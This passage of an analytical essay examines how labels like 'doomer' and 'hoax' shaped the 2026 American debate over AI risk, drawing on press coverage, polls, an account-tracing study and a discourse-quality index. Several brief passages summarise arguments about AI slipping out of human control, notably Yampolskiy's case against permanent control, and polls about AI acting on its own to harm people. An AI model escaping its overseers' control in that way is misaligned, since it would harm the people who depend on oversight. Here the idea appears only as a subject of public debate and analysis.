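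Two conservative sites were more suspicious. At Townhall, Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, used the neutral noun "researcher", but the full headline added that the story "Just Got a Lot More Complicated", and the page's search-engine keywords include "AI fearmongering". At RedState, Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, put "whistleblower" in quotation marks to suggest that Coxon did not deserve the name. That doubt has a reasonable basis, since Coxon mostly reported what his colleagues believed, not hidden wrongdoing. But he also claimed that executives told the press less than they said in private, which is the sort of thing whistleblowers disclose.

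As with Forlini's column, the noun was a poor indication of what the rest of the article was like, but five articles are too few to show how often this happens.

### Ten thousand posts and nine lines of attack

Tyler Johnston, an advocate on the AI safety side, suspected that the people complaining of an orchestrated campaign were running one. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes how he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X and to identify dozens of accounts that were promoting the backlash. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included:

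- Effective altruism is a "doomer cult".
- Concern about AI safety belongs to the "woke left".
- METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, deserves criticism.
- Existing liability laws can do the work of new regulation.

People had long made versions of these arguments, but Johnston found that each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay also drew attention to METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator.

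Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, the investment firm a16z, *All-In* and political groups that oppose AI regulation, such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Other active accounts had no known ties to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who dismiss the warnings as corporate hype.

Johnston's evidence is useful for showing who took part, but weaker for showing how much the attacks increased, because Johnston looked for accounts that were already making them. Suppose 1,200 people each post one criticism of AI safety groups during the year, 100 of them each month. A researcher who searches in September will find that month's 100 critics. A graph of their posts will stay at zero until September and then jump to 100, even though the monthly total has not changed.

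The real spike was probably not an illusion of this kind, since critics had an obvious reason to post after Coxon's thread. But supporters had the same reason. Counting posts from both sides, using accounts chosen before the resignation, would show whether critics reacted unusually strongly or everyone was talking about AI.

The timing of the responses cannot establish coordination either. By 25 September Coxon's thread had 173 million views, and dozens of people who dislike AI regulation could have responded to it without consulting each other. Better evidence would be payments, shared instructions, or many accounts posting the same odd phrase within minutes of each other. Johnston does establish that some of the loudest critics had an interest in the outcome.

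Johnston's categories also reflect his own position. "Doomer cult" is an insult, but the claim about liability is an ordinary policy argument, and its supporters might object to seeing it listed as an attack. He acknowledges the weakness on his own side, writing that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

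### The critics' evidence of a campaign

Critics of worry about AI also had evidence. On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represented many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organization. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied the report to the conservative forum Free Republic. The report cited "familiar sources", one of whom said the firm had also booked Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

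If this is right, Coxon's denial was misleading, and readers have some reason to be more careful about other claims that rest only on his word. The claim about Soares matters more for Sacks's theory, because it implies that someone at the firm knew about the resignation in advance. But helping Coxon publicize his resignation is different from arranging it, and the firm did not write Hubinger's post or cause the Hugging Face incident. The story was also presented as more certain as it spread. Ben Smith's headline used the word "receipts", slang for proof, although the announcement had cited unnamed sources.

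Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) had made a broader version of the charge three days earlier. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, describes a cycle in which AI companies commission safety evaluations, safety organizations publicize alarming incidents, and donors pay for journalism programmes that cover the risks. The resulting fear, the group says, increases demand for evaluators and regulators. It compares this to the growth of organizations that fought disinformation on social media, which it regards as a censorship industry.

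Its main example of someone who moved from one field to the other is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's reach without banning him, such as delaying posts for seven days. In 2023 he joined a committee advising OpenAI on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in public participation. One such career does not show that a whole field is partisan.

The article's complaint that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders has no bearing on whether METR can test an AI model competently. Its question about incentives is better, because an organization that evaluates AI gains influence if the law requires evaluators, and some of the institutions that assess AI companies receive support from investors in those companies. A rule could reduce this conflict of interest by letting a public body choose and pay the evaluators, much as bank supervisors do not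 depend on the bank's investors.

When faced with suggestions that industry figures were steering its policy, the White House defended its close ties to the industry rather than denying them. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) quotes a spokesperson, Kush Desai, who said that Trump listened to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders had helped to widen America's lead.

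Both sides were also openly funding politics. In the spring of 2026, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Innovation Council Action planned, with Sacks's blessing, to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections. Anthropic announced its own political action committee, which would support candidates from both parties. This spending helps explain why so many people heard these arguments.

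### "Likely", "risk" and "concerned"

Three pollsters asked Americans about AI that September. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, published on 16 September. CBS News released *Will AI harm humans?* on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. YouGov's October 2025 poll for Yahoo News provides an earlier figure.

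| Poll | Key words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How "likely" AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | A "moderate" or higher risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Worry that AI models will "act on their own to harm people" | Most |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | "Concerned" that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

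The increase from 53 to 73 percent in the table doesn't necessarily show that fear grew over the year, because the figures come from different questions. Someone who thinks AI has a 15 percent chance of destroying humanity should say no when asked whether that is likely. She might well call it a moderate risk, and she could certainly be very concerned about it. She would be missing from the first figure and included in the last without having changed her mind.

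"Threaten" also covers more than "destroy", and "potentially" expresses less certainty than "will". The CBS News wording covers even more, since an AI system could harm people without endangering humanity. Some of those who told Quinnipiac they were concerned may have been thinking of people using AI as a weapon. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting autonomously.

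Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Politico found that 48 percent of Americans thought AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans preferred slowing down to stopping. Many people who would choose a pause over carrying on may choose a milder option if one is offered.

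Landymore's headline is another example of the effect of wording, because none of these questions asked whether people were terrified. The 38 percent who told Quinnipiac they were "very concerned" probably come closest, and they are not a majority.

Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53 percent said more harm, little changed from March. Fear of extinction may still have changed, since a person can expect AI to help with everyday tasks and worry about where it is heading. There is better evidence that attention to AI increased. Johnston cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that AI gained more importance in the public's mind in one week of September than in the previous year.

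### A safety accord and a new name for AI

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but it left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

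The event let the administration accept safety measures without accepting regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Twelve days earlier, Karpf had asked whether the industry should police itself.

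The same day, Trump signed an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" across the federal government, as described in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost everything, and Coxon accused the companies of racing towards such a system. Under the order, a program that sorts forms at a federal agency is also "Super Intelligence". The new name sounds like praise, and it could blur an important distinction, because someone who proposes a ban on superintelligence may now seem to want to ban chatbots.

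The new name may not change anyone's opinion, since new names do not often have the effect that "welfare" had in the General Social Survey. It could hurt the administration if "super" makes the technology sound more powerful and therefore more frightening. Pollsters could test this by giving each term to half their respondents.

### Whether the labels worked

Johnston thought the campaign against AI safety was working "in many ways". That depends on what it was meant to achieve.

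There is little sign that words like "hoax" and "doomer" persuaded most people that the danger was imaginary. Only 26 percent told Politico that AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Politico published its poll two days after Trump's posts, so many of the interviews may have come before them. But at the end of the month, Quinnipiac found 73 percent concerned. That figure might have been higher if nobody had used those words, though a poll cannot show whether it would have been.

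The Quinnipiac results also show that people can believe a warning about AI without trusting the people who give it. In the poll, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47 percent must have given both answers. People may therefore be open to attacks on Amodei's honesty without becoming any less afraid of AI, and some may be afraid partly because they distrust the companies.

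Partisan division is harder to judge. Trump had put AI risk in the same category as climate change, on which Americans are deeply divided, and Basu reported that people inside AI companies feared their warnings would become "coded as anti-Trump politics". The Politico figures show some division, though not much:

| Opinion | Trump voters | Harris voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
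| AI is advanced enough to pause development | 44% | 58% | 14 points |
| Keep building powerful AI for its benefits | 40% | 28% | 12 points |

Trump called the risk a hoax, but a majority of his voters considered it at least moderate. The 17 percent of Americans who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity were evenly split between the parties. These figures come from one moment, so they cannot show whether the labels widened the gap. Kahan's experiments on nanotechnology suggest that the gap might grow if people associate the warnings with one political camp, and that support from someone like Musk, whom many conservatives trust, could help narrow it.

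The administration opposed binding rules before the September insults. In May, the White House considered reviewing advanced models before their release, after an Anthropic model called Mythos alarmed officials. Trump weakened a plan for a 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders warned that the delay could let China catch up. They persuaded him with an argument about competition, without calling Coxon a doomer.

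The labels did not prevent every concession. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord "advocated similar steps" for the rest of the industry. He now wanted a law that would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. In December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The warnings probably helped bring this about, but the Hugging Face incident, the fall in stock prices and the approaching elections may have helped too.

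The accord imposed no requirements, and the public wanted more. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it.

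## What labels do to the quality of the debate

Labels seem to have changed few minds about AI in September 2026, but a debate can get worse even when opinions stay the same. People may stop giving reasons, or respond to insults instead of arguments. To tell whether this has happened, researchers need a way to measure how well people argue.

### Scoring an argument

Political scientists have a measure that they designed for parliaments. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced the Discourse Quality Index in 2003, basing it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a discussion in which people give reasons, listen to each other and yield only to the better argument. A coder picks out each passage in which a speaker demands something and scores it on several scales, including these three:

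| Score | Justification | Respect for groups | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reason | Only negative statements | Ignored |
| 1 | A reason, but no explanation of how it supports the demand | Nothing openly negative or positive | Mentioned but belittled |
| 2 | One reason, with the link explained | At least one positive statement | Mentioned neutrally |
| 3 | Two or more such reasons | (no such score) | Mentioned and valued |

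Steenbergen and colleagues meant their scale to measure respect for the groups that a policy would help. In an argument about AI, it can measure respect for the people on the other side.

The index measures how people argue, not whether they are right, so a careful case for a false claim can get the highest score. The scales are best kept separate, because adding them up would let a high score for politeness offset a missing argument.

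In June 2026 Gary Marcus objected to David Sacks's word "doomerism", calling it an insult used to dismiss valid concerns. *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies* (Nusca, 2026) quotes a fuller argument that Sacks had posted on 5 June. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the AI companies. Sacks admitted that the idea appealed even to conservatives, and blamed AI executives for hyping the dangers without explaining the benefits. He wrote that the executives had begun to retreat from their predictions of massive job losses but had already lost the public's trust, and that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". He opposed it because it would speed up the merging of companies and government, and because a central government's AI would have "totalistic power" over information, decisions and behaviour.

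The table gives scores for the word on its own, Marcus's objection to it and Sacks's post, each followed by a version in neutral words. Another coder's scores might differ by a point.

| Statement | Justification | Respect | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That is doomerism", as the whole answer to a warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "That is worry about an AI catastrophe" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marcus: the word is an insult used to dismiss valid concerns | 1 | 0 | 0 |
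| The word is an inaccurate name for valid concerns | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sacks's post of 5 June | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The same post without "stupidity tax" | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Marcus gets 1 for justification because he gives a reason for objecting, but that sentence alone does not show that the concerns are valid. He gets 0 for respect because his only comment on Sacks's conduct is a criticism. Sacks gets 2 for justification because he explains how government ownership could do harm. But in the passages Nusca quotes, he attributes the bill's popularity to the executives' blunders and does not discuss whether the public deserves a share of the profits.

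Neutral words raise the score for respect by one point in all three cases and change no other score, but they make it easier to notice when an argument is missing. The reply "that is doomerism" sounds like an answer to a warning, while "that is worry about an AI catastrophe" clearly doesn't answer it.

### One name for two predictions

Writers who insult their opponents can also offer plenty of evidence. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You AI Doom*, a newsletter article, uses "AI doomerism" throughout but cites several studies to dispute Sanders's warnings of mass unemployment. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found mostly "stability" in the labour market, and Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. The writer concedes that hiring for junior software jobs has weakened, but suspects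 that employers are reacting to the frightening predictions. The article would score 3 for justification and 0 for respect.

The label still harms the debate there because it covers two different predictions. Sanders fears job losses, while the environmentalist Bill McKibben, whom the article also targets, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Employment figures up to early 2026 are relevant to Sanders's warning but almost irrelevant to McKibben's. When both men are called "doomers", evidence against one can seem to refute the other. The writer even complains that the prophecies are impossible to disprove shortly before saying that the data already contradict them, and both complaints could be fair only if they were about different prophecies.

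The Dossier treats people who warn about AI as climate alarmists under a new name. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, reverses the comparison by telling fellow liberals who doubt the danger that "the deniers are us". He softens the insult by including himself. But readers will probably prefer whichever comparison fits what they already think about climate change, and neither comparison gives them any information about AI.

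### The story of two camps

Labels also suggest how many sides there are. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the belief that people who worry about AI belong to one of two camps. According to the stereotype, the "Ethics" camp cares about discrimination and inequality, blames society for them and thinks AI is overhyped. The "Alignment" camp cares about extinction, sees it as a technical problem and believes the hype. This split differs from the one between doomers and accelerationists because the Ethics and Alignment camps both want AI companies to be more careful.

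Even the polite names for these camps are loaded. "Near term" can imply that people who worry about discrimination are short-sighted, and it is inaccurate, because discrimination will not end soon. "Long term" makes people who worry about losing control of AI sound far-sighted, although loss of control might cause serious harm within a decade. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies.

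Bristow and colleagues find that people in the Alignment group tend to think developers will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while those in the Ethics group think this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. The groups also differ over whether to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future generations, or those who are worst off now. But neither group trusts companies to regulate themselves, and both support many of the same policies.

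The camps also disagree internally. Bristow and colleagues list nine questions that divide people, such as whether companies benefit from talk of extinction and whether freely available models are dangerous. With two possible answers to each, there are 512 combinations of views, though people may not be spread evenly across them, because someone's answer to one question may predict the rest. Field's survey of AI experts found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Two camps may therefore be a fair summary of opinion on control, but a poor guide to what a particular person thinks about open models or corporate power.

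The label "left-wing critics of AI" would conceal the main disagreement between two left-wing writers in Jacobin. On 16 September 2026, the magazine published Richard Seymour's essay calling AI warnings a sales pitch. The next day it published Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which argues that the dangers are real as well. Both writers criticize the technology industry and agree that it exaggerates, but they disagree about whether there is any serious danger beyond the exaggeration. Phillips wants unions and governments to confront that danger together, without treating whistleblowers as "tech bros".

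Opposing labels can also hide agreement. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, a long critique of Sacks's podcast, accuses the hosts of attacking anyone worried about AI killing everyone. But it credits them with repeatedly agreeing that the existential risk is real, and calls this a chance to "extend an olive branch". If both sides accept that the risk exists, they could argue about its size and what to do about it.

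Bristow and colleagues worry about ideological sorting, in which opinions on separate questions line up into opposing groups. A sorted debate has fewer "surprising validators", people who can make one group's views understandable to another because nobody expects them to share those views. Phillips could be one for readers who assume that the left dismisses the risk of extinction as hype.

### Where the arguments diverge

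A more detailed test of the two-camp story comes from Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, a study first released in December 2025. They examined what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme, had said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. Their method works as follows:

1. Language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and effects, 1,943 in all, with the premises that support them. Two models do this separately and a third settles the result.
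2. The models sort the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. They also fill in premises that the guest left unstated, on the assumption that the argument was meant to be coherent. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one of these.
3. The researchers pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different person. The models judge whether somebody could consistently hold both.
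4. If not, the models look for the premises that clash and identify the "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two people settled the others.

On existential risk, 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on AI's effect on human relationships. On jobs and relationships, knowing that one guest is an optimist and the other a pessimist is usually not enough to tell whether they disagree.

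The next table compares the premises people used with the premises at the root of their disagreements. Definitions account for the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
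| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

On both subjects, people disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. Arguments about relationships focused less on the eventual effects of AI companions than on whether a friendship with a machine counts as a real one. However, the sample was too small to be sure that values and definitions were unusually important in these arguments.

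A listener would learn nothing from the labels "doomer" and "denier" about why Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about extinction. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop defences as it does. For instance, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that humanity would get no second chance. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements are whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from a failure, and whether past defences against new technologies are a useful precedent.

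The figures probably understate how much facts matter. One of Yampolskiy's factual premises is that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. Nobody disputes this, but it adds to the share of premises that are factual, which makes factual disagreement look rare by comparison. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this supports only the extraction, not the harder judgment of which disagreement is the root. Guests on one podcast that favours scientific and technical subjects may also argue less about values than politicians or trade unionists would. However, the finding doesn't depend on the podcast alone, because an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also traced their disagreements to forecasts and causes.

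The finding by Koçak and colleagues is also compatible with Kahan's research on nanotechnology. People with different values might prefer different forecasts, and would then disagree about the forecasts. Koçak and colleagues examined what people said, not why they believed it. They warn that disagreements about forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which evidence is less likely to resolve. This warning is similar to the identity argument against the word "doomer", and is just as untested.

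### What sharp words are good for

Marcus's complaint about an insult got the same 0 for respect as the insult itself. A measure that scores this way will tend to favour people who have nothing to complain about. The political scientist Lynn Sanders made a broader version of this objection in *Against Deliberation* (1997), arguing that a preference for calm, reasoned speech favours people others already listen to. Someone rejected for a job by a faulty program may have only a story and some anger to offer, and would score badly.

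Mild language can also hide harm. Bristow and colleagues object to calling a biased decision about someone's credit score or criminal record a "misalignment", a term that makes it sound like a minor technical fault. The harsher word "discrimination" is more accurate.

Some sharp phrases, such as "sales pitch", also give readers something to investigate, but "doomer" gives them little to check. The label saves time for readers who have already examined an argument, but only if the next person called a doomer is making the same one. The Dossier's treatment of Sanders and McKibben shows how easily that assumption can be wrong.

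Sharp words also draw attention, as Coxon's talk of gambling with lives did, and some of that attention may be dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* links increasingly dangerous talk about AI to extremist attacks. Its writer wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism", a word that people who warn about AI therefore use too, and notes that Dario Amodei raised a similar concern in early 2026. Some violent people hold apocalyptic beliefs, but this does not establish that calmer warnings would have stopped them. A calm description of a real danger could also frighten someone into violence.

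The same article illustrates a risk for the other side. It discusses white supremacist "accelerationists", who attack people and infrastructure to speed up the collapse of society. A reader who knows the word from news about terrorism could easily connect them with investors who want faster AI development, although the two groups have nothing to do with each other.

### Who keeps quiet

If labels silence people, the debate loses arguments, and no index can score arguments that were never made. There is some evidence that people are punished for raising concerns about AI. Bristow and colleagues cite reports that employers penalized researchers for drawing attention to present harms, and that people worried about catastrophe felt they had been punished socially and professionally. These reports are more credible because they come from both camps, but they do not establish how common the problem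 is. The risk of losing a job is also a much stronger reason to stay silent than the risk of being labeled.

Coxon's claim that many of his colleagues sounded calmer in the press than in private is more direct evidence of restraint. Fear of being called a "doomer" is only one possible reason. Employees may also worry about their employer's share price, or they may be less certain than they sound in private. The evidence is weaker still for government officials. People inside AI companies feared that the public would see their warnings as anti-Trump politics, and officials may have had the same fear, but this is a guess.

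Climate science offers a partial parallel. *Climate change prediction* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, argued that scientists accused of alarmism had tended to underestimate the effects of warming. It called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it largely to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism. *Seepage* (2015), by Stephan Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, suggested that the accusations themselves had made scientists more cautious. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the caution that scientists learn in training. Also, no one can yet compare predictions of an AI catastrophe with the outcome, as Brysse and colleagues could with some climate projections.

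Pressure can also make a researcher who thinks the danger is small hesitate to say so among colleagues who expect the worst. The participant who showed surprise at other people's P(doom) admitted to this hesitation.

Asking people directly whether a label has silenced them may not work, since those who fear the label may not want to admit it. Researchers could use a list experiment instead. They would show half of a group of AI researchers four ordinary reasons for not speaking publicly in the past year, such as lack of time, and ask how many applied to them, but not which ones. The other half would see the same list plus "I did not want people to call me a doomer". Averages of 1.6 and 1.8 would mean that about 20 percent had kept quiet for that reason. A second version could replace "doomer" with "denier" or "shill".

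The method protects people's privacy but needs many respondents. With 500 people in each half of the sample and a standard deviation of one item, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The survey could detect the problem if one researcher in five stayed silent out of fear, but it would probably miss it if one in twenty did.
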